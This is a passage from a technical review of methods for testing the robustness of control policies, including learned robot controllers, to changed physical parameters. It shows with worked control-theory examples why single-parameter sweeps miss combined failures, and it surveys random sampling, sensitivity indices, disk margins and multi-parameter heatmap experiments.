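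Volume also gives the corners as much weight as the centre, while real machines may cluster around the nominal values. Even if they do, few will be near a swept line when many parameters vary. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports that when k inputs vary independently with normal distributions and k is large, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell about √(k − 1) standard deviations from the centre. With ten parameters, a typical machine is three standard deviations from nominal, even though each parameter is off by only about one. The chance that at least nine of the ten lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of nominal is about one in a billion. Real robots are therefore almost never close to a swept line, so the sweep is useful for them only if results along the lines predict what happens elsewhere.

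### When single sweeps are enough

One can write the return as a sum of separate effects and interactions. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes a version called the anchored decomposition, which starts from a fixed reference point. With the nominal model as the reference, it reads

J(θ) = J(θ₀) + Σ fᵢ(θᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(θᵢ, θⱼ) + …,

where the first sum runs over single parameters, the second over pairs, and later ones over larger groups. The first two kinds of term are

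fᵢ = J(only i changed) − J(θ₀),

fᵢⱼ = J(i and j changed) − J(only i changed) − J(only j changed) + J(θ₀).

The function fᵢ is the robustness curve for parameter i, shifted so that it is zero at the nominal value. A sweep measures J(θ₀) and points on these curves. With eight parameters, it does not measure the 28 terms for pairs or the 219 terms for larger groups. If all of these unmeasured terms are zero, J is additive, and the curves determine the return everywhere in Θ.

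Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis only for models proven to be linear. That restriction is right for the common design that tests just the two ends of each parameter's range, but it is stricter than necessary for a full sweep. A curve with eleven points can show a nonlinear response to one parameter, though it can't show interactions between parameters.

Even for an additive return, the lowest point on any curve isn't the worst case. The worst case adds up the largest drop from every curve:

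min J = J(θ₀) + Σ min fᵢ.

Suppose a policy returns 3,600 at the nominal model and loses up to 300 when any one of eight parameters is varied alone. Its return never falls below 3,300 in a single-parameter sweep. If the parameters don't interact, the losses add, and the return is 1,200 with all eight at their worst values. With a threshold of 2,500, the policy passes every single-parameter test but fails the combined one. This sum requires only the single-parameter curves and is a useful first check on a claim of robustness.

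*Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (2023) gives some support for relying on low-order terms, noting that an expansion cut off after the first few orders can usually approximate a function well. However, *High-Dimensional Dynamic Stochastic Model Representation* (2022) warns that a careless choice of reference point may lead to large errors. A sweep's reference point is the nominal model, where the return often peaks, making it a rather untypical point from which to predict the return elsewhere.

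Monotonicity also helps. The return is monotonic if changing a parameter in a given direction always raises it or always lowers it, whatever the other parameters are. For example, more delay might always lower the return and more friction always raise it. The worst case is then the corner of the parameter space where every parameter is at its unfavourable extreme. The sweep shows which extreme that is for each parameter, so one extra run at that corner gives the worst-case return. For eight parameters, this makes 82 runs in total.

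When a policy's return peaks at the nominal model, the return isn't monotone across the whole range. The worst case is still at a corner if the return has no interior dip along any line parallel to an axis, because the lowest value on each such line is then at one of its ends. But the tester may have to check all 2ᵏ corners, or 256 for eight parameters, which takes about three times as many evaluations as the sweep and far fewer than the grid. If there is a dip, the worst case may not be at a corner. This can happen when a robot shakes at one particular delay and recovers at a longer one.

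### Falls and lost contact

A walking robot's return may not change gradually as its parameters vary, and the effects of separate changes may not add up. Suppose the Hopper's gait needs 75% of the torque that its motors can supply. A heavier torso that raises the required torque by a fifth brings this to 90%, and motors that are 20% weaker bring it to 94%. The robot can still walk with either change alone, so the return curve for each parameter looks flat. Both changes together bring it to 112%, and the robot falls. If the return drops from 3,200 to 600, the two main effects are zero and the interaction is −2,600.

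Interactions can also have the opposite sign. If a slippery floor and a heavier torso each reduce the robot's return from 3,200 to 700, an additive formula predicts a return of −1,800 for both together. Once the robot has fallen, it can't lose much more return, so the true value is probably near zero. When returns can't go much below zero, the effects of two changes that each remove more than half of the return can't be additive.

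Contact with the ground adds interactions of its own. The greatest sideways force that a foot can exert before it slips is the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. That second force depends on the robot's mass and motion, so the effects of friction and mass multiply. When the foot leaves the ground, friction has no effect at all. A study of rover wheels on simulated terrain gives some related evidence. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) found non-negligible interactions that involved the wheel's width ratio and the shape of its treads. Those are design parameters of a wheel and no learned policy was under test, so this only suggests what to expect in other contact problems. (Later experiments measure interactions for learned controllers directly.)

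*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng et al., 2022) describes the response of legged robots as non-Lipschitz, meaning that there is no fixed limit on how much the response can change per unit of change in the input. Without that limit, a tester can't calculate how closely to space the test points, and even a fine grid can miss a failure that lies between them.

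### Drawing the dynamics at random

Instead of choosing points on lines or a grid, a tester can draw complete parameter lists θ at random from Θ and record the lowest return. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived how many draws this takes, and Khargonekar and Tikku reached the same result independently. The number is

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With enough independent draws from the parameter space Θ, the tester can be confident at level 1 − δ that the probability of drawing a setting with a return below the lowest one found is at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, this requires N = 459 draws.

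If the worst-performing part of Θ has total probability ε, one draw misses it with probability 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for N gives the formula. Wei and colleagues used the same calculation for repeated episodes on one robot, whereas here each draw is a different robot.

The derivation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 459 draws are enough for three parameters or three hundred. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises N only to 688, whereas lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 instead raises it to 4,603. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) shows that the bound is exact when the returns have a continuous distribution. If many robots have exactly the same return, fewer draws may be enough.

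If the tester used the eight-parameter sweep's 81 runs on random draws from Θ instead, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 3.6% of Θ has a return below the lowest one measured. The sweep supports no such statement without an assumption about how the parameters interact. But random draws don't produce the sweep's readable curves, and they make it harder to diagnose what went wrong.

The guarantee leaves a fraction ε of the parameter space unexamined, and the controller may fail badly there. For example, a robot might fall whenever all eight parameters are on the unfavourable side of nominal. This region is 1/256 of the cube, or 0.4%, which is within the 1% allowance. All 459 draws miss it with a probability of about one in six, and the one-at-a-time sweep always misses it.

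Random sampling can miss failures close to the nominal model. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu test the stability of a control loop with four uncertain parameters, each between −½ and ½. All 4,603 random combinations they draw are stable, so with 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of the parameter box is unstable. But the loop loses stability whenever the first parameter equals 0.01, which is 2% of the way from the centre of the box to its edge, whatever the other three are. The failures they identify there lie on a slice with zero volume, so random draws have no chance of hitting it. Bai and colleagues present the example as a success, because accepting a small risk of instability lets an engineer use a box more than six million times larger than a box around the nominal point that already contains unstable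 combinations. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what instability would do to the plant.

(In this example a sweep of the first parameter at steps of 0.01 would land on the failure, while one with eleven values across the range would miss it.)

Bai and colleagues also consider what it would take to land near the worst point. To be within r of that point in every coordinate, a draw must fall in a box of volume (2r)ᵏ, or less if the point is near an edge. With r = 0.05 and eight parameters, the box fills at most one hundred-millionth of the parameter space. The number of draws needed to find the worst case therefore does depend on k, which is why some testers use a directed search instead.

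The answer also depends on the distribution of the draws. Bai and colleagues point out that the estimated risk is zero if the distribution gives the bad region no weight. The uniform distribution is a natural default, and they prove that it needs the fewest draws to come close to the worst value over all Lipschitz functions. That proof doesn't help much with legged robots if Weng and colleagues are right about how those robots respond. What counts as uniform also depends on the parameter's scale, since drawing uniformly over friction puts the draws in different places than drawing uniformly over its logarithm.

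The basic argument assumes that J(θ) is measured exactly, but a batch of episodes gives only an estimate. The formula still holds for the measured scores, but the 1% now refers to pairs of a robot and a batch. If each run is one episode, a 1% failure rate could mean that one robot in a hundred always falls or that every robot falls once in a hundred episodes. Telling these cases apart takes more data. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses two tolerances, α₁ for the share of states that may be bad and α₂ for the chance of failure allowed at each of the others. One of its guarantees needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(α₁α₂), so two tolerances of 1% contribute a factor of 10,000.

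### Better designs for the same number of runs

In the 81-run sweep, each parameter takes only 11 different values and is at its nominal value in 71 of the runs. Latin hypercube sampling with 81 runs divides each parameter's range into 81 equal intervals, samples each interval once, and combines the parameters' intervals at random. Each parameter then takes 81 different values, and all eight parameters change together.

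Low-discrepancy sequences also spread the points evenly, but by a fixed rule. *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2017) explains that discrepancy is the largest mismatch, over all boxes inside the cube, between the number of points in a box and the number its volume would predict. The widely used Sobol' sequences keep discrepancy small, but they are less even in the later coordinates, so it makes sense to assign the parameters that probably matter most to the first ones. The formula for N assumes independent draws and doesn't carry over directly to Latin hypercubes or Sobol' sequences.

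Testers can keep changing one parameter at a time but do so from several starting points. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) calls this a radial design. The tester picks a random θ, changes each parameter once from there, and repeats the procedure from another random θ. With eight parameters, each start takes nine runs, so 81 runs cover nine starts. The differences in return are the "elementary effects" used in Morris screening, a method for finding out which inputs matter with few runs. Suppose that lowering friction reduces return by 100 at some starts and by 2,500 at others. Then friction either interacts with another parameter or has a strongly curved effect of its own, and in both cases it is worth testing further. An ordinary sweep with one changed value per parameter is a radial design with a single start, so adding more starts takes little new code.

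Sobol' indices measure interactions as shares of the variance of J when θ varies at random over Θ. The first-order index Sⱼ is the share that would disappear on average if the tester could fix parameter j. The total index Tⱼ adds every interaction that involves j. With three parameters,

T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃.

If Sⱼ = Tⱼ, parameter j acts additively, and if this holds for every parameter, the return is additive in all of them. Suppose a robot returns 0 if its torso is heavier than nominal and its motors are weaker than nominal, and 3,000 otherwise. Sweeping either parameter alone from the nominal model gives a constant return of 3,000. If both parameters are drawn uniformly from ranges centered on their nominal values, a quarter of the robots fail, each S is 1/3, and each T is 2/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two parameters.

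Such indices require more simulator runs than a sweep. The estimator that Lo Piano and colleagues describe takes N(k + 1) runs, where N is now the number of random base points. With 1,000 base points and eight parameters, this is 9,000 runs, or up to 180 million simulator steps at 20 episodes per run. Using fewer episodes is risky because the estimator squares the difference between two returns, so independent noise raises every Tⱼ, which can look like interaction. Using the same random starts for both runs should reduce the problem.

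The indices also depend on the assumed distributions. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, cite earlier work in which changing the distribution changed how the inputs ranked. Because the indices measure shares of variance, a parameter that causes rare but severe falls can rank below one that slightly changes every robot's speed.

### Global methods and learned controllers

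Researchers already use random sampling to test learned controllers. Weng and colleagues applied it to legged-robot controllers, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, to find a set of states in which each robot is probably safe and to estimate how safe it is there. They observed many safety outcomes that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported before. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a similar test that treats a learned policy and its safety certificate as a black box and counts unsafe trajectories. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) checks a neural controller by sampling states, with a sample size that doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space. These guarantees concern states and trajectories, so a tester would also have to sample θ to support a claim about changed dynamics.

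AIProbe, a tool for testing autonomous agents, comes closer to changing the environment itself. It uses Latin hypercube sampling to generate 100 environments that differ in features such as grid size and the number of lava tiles (*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, 2025).

Work on learned controllers also uses Sobol' indices, but often for purposes other than measuring how a frozen policy's return depends on the plant's physics. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026), for example, computes them for the inputs of a learned policy to find which ones drive its output. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) applies them to a simplified reactor model with more than 500 trainable parameters to choose which parameters to update from measurements.

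Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, used a related method to plan training for a cart that must swing a pendulum upright. They sampled 10,000 parameter combinations and used derivatives to estimate each parameter's overall influence. Based on the results, they chose three motor parameters with low to moderate influence and varied them by up to 5% during training. The resulting policy was their only swing-up policy that worked on the real machine. Others had trained with four parameters or all of them varying by up to 10%, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the parameters chosen from the effect of the range width. The analysis also covered the pendulum falling freely, without a controller. Feedback can cancel the effect of one parameter and amplify that of another, so a ranking for the uncontrolled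 plant may not hold once the policy is controlling it.

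## How a controller can pass every single test and fail a combined one

A controller keeps reacting to the results of its own earlier commands, so changing one physical parameter can alter how much another matters. Two examples from control theory show how large this effect can be. Their controllers are linear and simple enough to solve exactly, so noise, an unlucky training run or too few episodes can't explain the failures.

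Both examples concern stability. A control loop is stable if the deviation after a small push dies away, and unstable if it grows.

### Actuator gain and delay

Consider a slide on a rail that moves at k times whatever command it receives. Control engineers write this plant as k/s and call it an integrator, because its position adds up all past commands. The controller measures the slide's distance x from its target and sends the command −Kx, so a larger K gives a faster correction. If each command takes effect τ seconds late, the distance follows

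x′(t) = −Kk · x(t − τ).

*Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the exact condition for stability:

0 < Kkτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

At the upper limit, the slide oscillates with constant amplitude, so x(t) = sin ωt. Its velocity, ω cos ωt, must equal −Kk sin(ωt − ωτ). This holds when ω = Kk and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, ωτ = π/2, so Kkτ = π/2.

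Suppose Kk is 5 per second and τ is 0.1 seconds, so the nominal product is 0.5. If the gain is multiplied by g and the delay by d, the loop stays stable as long as g · d < π. It therefore stays stable if either one triples alone, but becomes unstable if both double.

| Gain | Delay | Kkτ | What happens after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 0.5 | The slide settles with hardly any oscillation |
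| × 3 | × 1 | 1.5 | Each oscillation is about 12% smaller than the last |
| × 1 | × 3 | 1.5 | Each oscillation is about 12% smaller than the last |
| × 2 | × 2 | 2.0 | Each oscillation is about 1.9 times as large as the last |

Steven Frank's 2018 textbook *Control Theory Tutorial* plots this loop with Kk = 5. The oscillations die out when the delay is 0.25 seconds and grow when it is 0.33 seconds, which agrees with the calculated limit of 0.314 seconds.

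A tester who swept actuator strength alone up to three times its nominal value, and then delay alone over the same range, would find the loop stable at every point. But the loop is unstable for 64% of the combinations of strength and delay between nominal and triple.

The phase margin helps explain why. It is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop can tolerate at the frequency where a signal returns from around the loop at its original size. The nominal loop has a phase margin of 61°, and doubling the delay reduces it by 29°. Doubling the gain doubles that frequency and leaves a margin of 33°. At the higher frequency, doubling the delay adds 57° of lag instead of 29°, which exceeds the remaining margin and makes the loop unstable.

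The same pattern holds, with different numbers, for learned policies, which act in fixed time steps. Let b be the share of the measured distance that the slide covers in one step. With no delay beyond the step itself, the loop is stable for b below 2. The limit falls to 1 with a one-step delay and to about 0.62 with a two-step delay. At b = 0.6, the loop stays stable with a tripled gain and no delay, or with a two-step delay and the nominal gain. But with the two-step delay, an actuator that is only 5% too strong makes it unstable. Separate tests of actuator gearing and delay, like those in RobustRLlib, can't reveal this kind of interaction.

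Weaker actuators make the slide more tolerant of delay, so a test that combined delay only with weak actuators would miss the combined failure. A machine that falls over without control also needs a minimum gain, so it can fail if the gain is too low or too high.

Even a change that sounds helpful can destabilize a loop that responds late. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* describes a stable loop that becomes unstable when a time-varying extra pull towards the target is added. For example, in the stepwise loop with b = 1.8, each step normally takes the slide from a distance of 1 to −0.8, so its swings shrink. If a strong extra pull acts during the first 30% of each step, the slide reaches the target early, but the command from the start of the step still applies and pushes it on to about −1.26, so its swings grow.

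### The spinning satellite

The slide's oscillations last longer as either parameter grows, which gives some warning. The spinning satellite, a standard example in multivariable control, can lose stability without any such warning from its single-loop margins. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) takes the example from a 1978 paper by the control theorist John Doyle. The example also appears in the textbooks by Zhou, Doyle and Glover and by Skogestad and Postlethwaite.

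The satellite spins about one axis, and two actuators control its rotation rates x₁ and x₂ about the other two. The spin couples these rates with a strength a = 10. The equations below write out the model that JuliaHub's *Robustness analysis of a MIMO system* uses:

x₁′ = a·x₂ + u₁, y₁ = x₁ + a·x₂,

x₂′ = −a·x₁ + u₂, y₂ = x₂ − a·x₁.

The controller sends each measurement back with a minus sign, u₁ = −y₁ and u₂ = −y₂. If the actuators are slightly too strong or too weak, their true gains are 1 + e₁ and 1 + e₂. Substituting these gives

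x₁′ = −(1 + e₁)x₁ − a·e₁·x₂,

x₂′ = −(1 + e₂)x₂ + a·e₂·x₁.

With perfect actuators, the feedback cancels the coupling and each rate dies away on its own. An error in the first actuator leaves part of the coupling in place, so x₂ disturbs x₁. But x₁ has no effect on x₂, so the disturbance dies away. If both actuators have errors, each rate disturbs the other, which creates a new feedback loop. When the errors have opposite signs, this loop amplifies deviations, and its strength grows with a².

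The characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine whether deviations grow, is

s² + (2 + e₁ + e₂)s + 1 + e₁ + e₂ + (a² + 1)e₁e₂.

A second-order loop like this is stable exactly when the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive. With e₂ = 0, the polynomial factors into (s + 1)(s + 1 + e₁), so the loop is stable for any positive gain in the first actuator. The same holds for the second actuator. Seiler and colleagues report that each loop has an infinite upper gain margin and a phase margin of 90°.

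| Error in actuator 1 | Error in actuator 2 | Constant term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +900% | 0 | 10 | Stable |
| −90% | 0 | 0.1 | Stable |
| +10% | +10% | 2.21 | Stable |
| −10% | −10% | 1.81 | Stable |
| +10% | −10% | −0.01 | Unstable |

A one-at-a-time sweep can't reveal this failure because the term that can cause instability contains the product e₁e₂, which is zero whenever either error is zero. A wider range or finer spacing doesn't help. With only one error, the polynomial doesn't contain a, so the satellite has the same stability limits as a plant with a = 0. That plant is two unconnected integrators and remains stable with any pair of positive gains.

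Slides from NASA illustrate the example with a plot of the stable region, with one actuator gain on each axis. Each single sweep follows a line that stays inside the region for every positive gain, but the diagonal, along which both gains change, reaches the boundary after a short distance.

Testing all four corners of the ±10% square would find the failure, but two plausible shortcuts would also miss it. Scaling both actuators by the same factor, as many tests of motor strength do, misses it because the satellite remains stable for every positive common factor. Using the single sweeps to guess the worst corner misses it too. Lower gain slows the recovery in each sweep, so a tester would naturally guess the corner where both actuators are weak, and the satellite is stable there.

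### Margins that cover all combinations

Control engineers responded to such examples by calculating how large a combined change a loop can tolerate. For a single loop, this gives the disk margin. The method multiplies the loop's response by a complex number f, whose size represents a change in gain and whose angle represents a change in phase. In its symmetric form,

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α.

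For α = 2/3, this covers gains from half to twice nominal, along with phase shifts of up to about 37°, though not every pairing of the two extremes. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the set. Seiler and colleagues show that for a linear loop it equals

α_max = 1 / max |(S − T)/2|,

where S = 1/(1 + L), T = L/(1 + L), L is the loop's response at a given frequency, and the maximum runs over all frequencies. The calculation therefore covers infinitely many changes without simulating any of them.

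One example from Seiler and colleagues has a phase margin of 45° and tolerates gains from 0.2 to 2.1 times nominal, but a small change in gain and phase together destabilizes it. They remark that this rarely mattered when engineers designed simple controllers by hand from graphs. An automated search over a rich class of controllers, however, can improve both separate margins while making the combined one worse. Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, though they don't mention it at that point.

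The satellite needs a margin for several loops at once. The analysis puts a separate δᵢ at each uncertain place and collects them in a diagonal matrix Δ. The rest of the loop becomes a matrix M that depends on frequency. The loop reaches the edge of stability when

det(I − MΔ) = 0

at some frequency. Doyle's structured singular value, μ(M), is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ that satisfies this equation, where size means the largest |δᵢ|. The multi-loop disk margin is 1 divided by the highest value of μ over all frequencies.

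For errors at the satellite's two inputs, the margin is 0.0997, which corresponds to gains between 0.905 and 1.105. The bound is tight here because gains of 1.105 and 1/1.105 make the polynomial's constant term zero.

"Structured" refers to the form of Δ, which the engineer has to choose. When Seiler and colleagues add errors at the satellite's two sensors to those at its two actuators, the tolerance falls from about 10% to about 5%. In an aircraft example, the gain at the plant input can range from 0.44 to 2.26 if it is the only error. If the aerodynamic force and moment can also be wrong, the guaranteed range for each of the three gains is only 0.65 to 1.54. A certificate of this kind covers every combination in the stated set, but it does not cover a sensor error left out of that set, just as a sweep does not cover a parameter that was never varied.

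μ is hard to compute exactly, so software computes an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound gives a guaranteed margin, and the lower bound comes with a specific change that destabilizes the model. MathWorks recommends trying this change in a detailed nonlinear simulation. Someone testing a learned policy can use it as a combined condition, even when the linear model is too crude for the guaranteed margin to apply. The free Python library python-control also has a disk-margin routine, and its examples include the satellite.

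### Linear analysis of neural policies

A neural policy isn't linear, but a smooth one is nearly linear close to an operating point where the machine can stay at rest. If x* is that point and u* the action that holds the machine there, then

π(x) ≈ u* + G(x − x*),

where the matrix G contains the derivatives of the actions with respect to the observations. Standard deep-learning software can compute G from the frozen network. The engineer then linearizes the plant at the same point and treats G as an ordinary controller, so the calculations for the satellite apply unchanged. A policy with memory needs a few extra state variables.

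*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) uses this idea in a proof. Its controller is a linear rule plus a learned correction that shrinks with the square of the distance from the target. Close enough to the target, the correction is negligible, so the controller inherits the linear rule's local stability. It must also inherit the rule's local margins, including any weakness to combined errors.

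ReLU networks, which are made of flat pieces joined at creases, need more care because a crease may pass through the operating point. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) studies the simple case of a plant with one state and a policy with one gain for positive deviations and another for negative ones. For a plant xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ, it computes 1 − |a + bKᵢ| for each gain Kᵢ and uses the smaller value as the margin. In simulations that included a 500-neuron policy, the margin stayed positive throughout training, and a policy that started with a small margin quickly gained a larger one.

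Linearization supports conclusions only near the chosen point, and it doesn't determine how near. It suits a balancing pole or a hovering drone better than the Hopper, which is never at rest while it travels. An engineer can linearize a repeating gait from one stride to the next, but a large enough change makes the foot slip or land at a different time, and then the linear model no longer applies.

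Quadratic constraints avoid the restriction to small deviations, at the price of a more cautious answer. They replace each neuron with an inequality. For a tanh neuron with input v and output w, the output always lies between 0 and v, so

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

A similar inequality describes an uncertain actuator gain. If p is the command and the actuator adds an error q of at most 5% of p, then 0.05²p² − q² ≥ 0. A computer then searches for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, comparable to stored energy, that decreases for all signals satisfying the inequalities. If it finds one, the loop is stable for every combination of errors in the set, but the loop may still be stable if the search fails. Some such limit is unavoidable because deciding stability can be NP-hard even for a network with one neuron, as *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes.

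Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, built this test into reinforcement learning. After each learning step, their method checks whether the controller has the required disk margin. If it can't certify this, it replaces the controller with a nearby one that it can certify. They used a 16-neuron network to control a flexible rod on a cart and required a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees tolerance of gain increases of about 40% or decreases of about 30%.

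Two unconstrained networks scored about 3,000 on a scale that ends at 4,000. The certified network scored about 2,250, a quarter less, but still much better than the roughly 1,500 of a linear controller with the same guarantee. However, Junnarkar and colleagues calculated the margin for a rigid rod and trained on a flexible one, so the certificate doesn't strictly cover the simulated machine.

Newer methods handle much larger networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a spacecraft docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, a common size for reinforcement-learned policies. The network adds a correction to a linear controller and was trained on examples, not rewards. The analysis allows each of the two thrusters to be up to 5% too strong or too weak, independently of the other. The certificate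 therefore covers cases where one thruster is too strong and the other too weak, which a one-at-a-time sweep would miss.

Wang and colleagues also bound how strongly a thrust disturbance can affect the spacecraft's motion. The full calculation gives a bound of 1.15 and their faster method gives 1.23. An older method, which describes the whole network by a single gain, gives 1.79. In a separate test with 50 neurons per layer, the full calculation handled 60 layers but exceeded a laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory at 80 layers. Versions of the faster method handled 5,000 layers.

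The plant model is therefore now a bigger obstacle than network size, at least for feedforward policies like these. In the docking study the plant is linear apart from the thruster errors, whereas a walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground.

The uncertainty set can also be a box of physical parameters, as in a sweep. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, let the entries of the plant's matrices vary within intervals and demonstrate their certificates on a pendulum and a mass on a spring. But one physical parameter often appears in several entries, so treating those entries as independent adds combinations that no real machine could have and makes the test more conservative.

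Another approach restricts training to policies whose structure guarantees stability. *React to Surprises* (2025) tests such policies on a linear model of a cart and pole with different pole masses. The learned nonlinear policy outperformed a linear controller designed for the nominal mass, apparently because it learned to adapt to the mass.

### Why return can hide a shrinking margin

Return may reveal little about how far the parameters can move before the loop fails. Suppose that small random pushes disturb the slide constantly and the reward penalizes the average squared distance from the target. For pushes of fixed strength, that average is proportional to

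(1 + sin Kkτ) / (Kk · cos Kkτ).

Doubling the gain from its nominal value changes this penalty by only about 1%, so a sweep of gain alone would give nearly the same return at both values. But it also halves the factor by which the delay can increase before the loop becomes unstable, from 3.14 to 1.57. Doubling only the delay roughly doubles the penalty, while doubling both makes it grow without limit. Adding the two separate effects would have predicted a penalty of about twice nominal.

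Optimizing the return can even reduce the margin. At the nominal delay, the penalty is lowest when the gain is 48% above nominal, where it is about 9% smaller than at the nominal gain. But at this higher gain, the delay can increase only by a factor of 2.1 before it exceeds the tolerable limit. Training only at the nominal delay would favor this gain.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the same conflict with a learned policy. They used another of Doyle's examples, an unstable plant whose controller receives only one noisy measurement. The best policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum, but a 1.1% increase in the plant's gain destabilized the loop. With the optimal controller, a 0.07% increase was enough.

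Venkataraman and Seiler then trained policies 25 times on a simplified flexible aircraft. All the policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072. But their disk margins, expressed as the largest tolerable gain factor, ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. Policies with similar returns were therefore guaranteed to tolerate gain increases of anywhere from about 1% to 31%.

Randomly varying the input gain during training increased the margins in both examples but also raised the cost. Stronger random disturbances are not a substitute for varying the gain. In Doyle's example, they make the optimal controller's margins smaller because they enter from outside rather than changing the feedback itself, as a gain error does.

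A reward that levels off hides even more. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a small network to balance a pendulum on a cart. It earned 1 point for every time step with the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. A policy that barely stays within those limits earns as much as one that keeps both almost still, so the return doesn't change until the policy starts to fail.

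Short episodes can hide the failure. With errors of +10% and −10%, the satellite's deviation grows by only about 0.5% per second, so it would be only about 4% larger after eight seconds, the length of a full Hopper run. If both errors double to 20%, the deviation almost triples every second. A tester who looked only at return might conclude that the controller becomes unsafe somewhere between 10% and 20%, although the loop is already unstable at 10%.

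Return can also fall while the loop remains stable. If the satellite's first actuator is twice as strong as expected, a deviation of 1 in x₂ drives x₁ to −2.5 before both decay to zero. A reward for steady rotation would drop, so the sweep would show that the actuator matters, but not how close the loop is to failure when the second actuator also has the wrong strength.

Testers can measure the margin without a model. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes experiments that estimate the gain and delay margins from whether each trial succeeds or fails. Repeating the delay experiment at several actuator gains would trace the boundary of the stable combinations of gain and delay, a curve that *Control Theory Tutorial* plots for the integrator. On a nonlinear machine, the boundary may also depend on how hard the tester pushes the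 machine, so the result should include the size of the push.

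## Experiments that change several parameters at once

The slide and satellite examples prove that a controller can pass every single-parameter sweep and still fail when two parameters are off at once. But textbook authors chose them to make that point, so the examples don't show how often learned controllers fail this way. The simplest experiment for measuring that is to test controllers over a grid of values for two parameters.

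### Heatmaps of mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues published heatmaps of mass and friction in 2017, and later work on adversarial training kept the format. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used these heatmaps for the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Their method, ROLAH, trains a policy against a group of opponents that push on the robot, and maximizes its average return against the few that lower its return most. They compared ROLAH with TRPO trained without an opponent, with RARL, which has one opponent, and with RAP, which draws an opponent at random from a population. They trained all the policies at a single combination of mass and friction, and each cell averages ten seeds.

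In a grid of mass and friction values, the row and column that cross at the training values are the two single-parameter sweeps, and every other cell changes both parameters. If mass and friction don't interact, the rows differ only by a constant. A row that falls more steeply than the row through the training values is therefore a sign of interaction.

On the Hopper, ROLAH's return fell about equally in every direction from the training values, and more slowly than the other methods' returns. ROLAH clearly outperformed them on HalfCheetah but was only competitive on Walker2d. Dong and colleagues also plotted how the returns were distributed over the test conditions, and ROLAH's distributions had no extremely low values. Such a plot makes bad cells easy to notice but doesn't show where they are in the grid, so a reader can't tell whether a single sweep would have found them.

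ROLAH already had some of its advantage at the training values. Its normalized return on the undisturbed Hopper was 0.95, against 0.78 to 0.84 for the other methods, and this higher starting point raises its whole map. Dong and colleagues didn't need to separate that effect from interaction between the parameters, because they used the maps to rank methods.

### The lowest return at a given grid distance

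Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, reduce a heatmap to a short list of numbers. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built RobustRLlib.) Their measure, ρ-robustness, treats the grid as a set of square rings around the nominal cell and takes the lowest average return in each ring:

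ρ-robustness(π) = min { J(π, θᵢⱼ) : max(|i − c|, |j − c|) = ρ }.

Here i and j count grid cells along the two axes, and c is the position of the nominal cell on both. Ring ρ has 8ρ cells, and the two single sweeps pass through only four of them. On an 11 × 11 grid the outermost ring has 40 cells, so the single sweeps cover a tenth of those cells.

Chen, Liu and colleagues used such a grid on two simulated tasks, a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and a four-legged robot (Ant). They multiplied the mass and friction of all the bodies by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. Their method, PPO-PGDLC, modifies the standard algorithm PPO. It trains the controller as if each next state were somewhat worse than the simulated one, and it keeps the network that predicts future reward from changing too sharply. The setting ε limits how much worse that state can be. The table gives results for ε = 0.003, averaged over four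 seeds.

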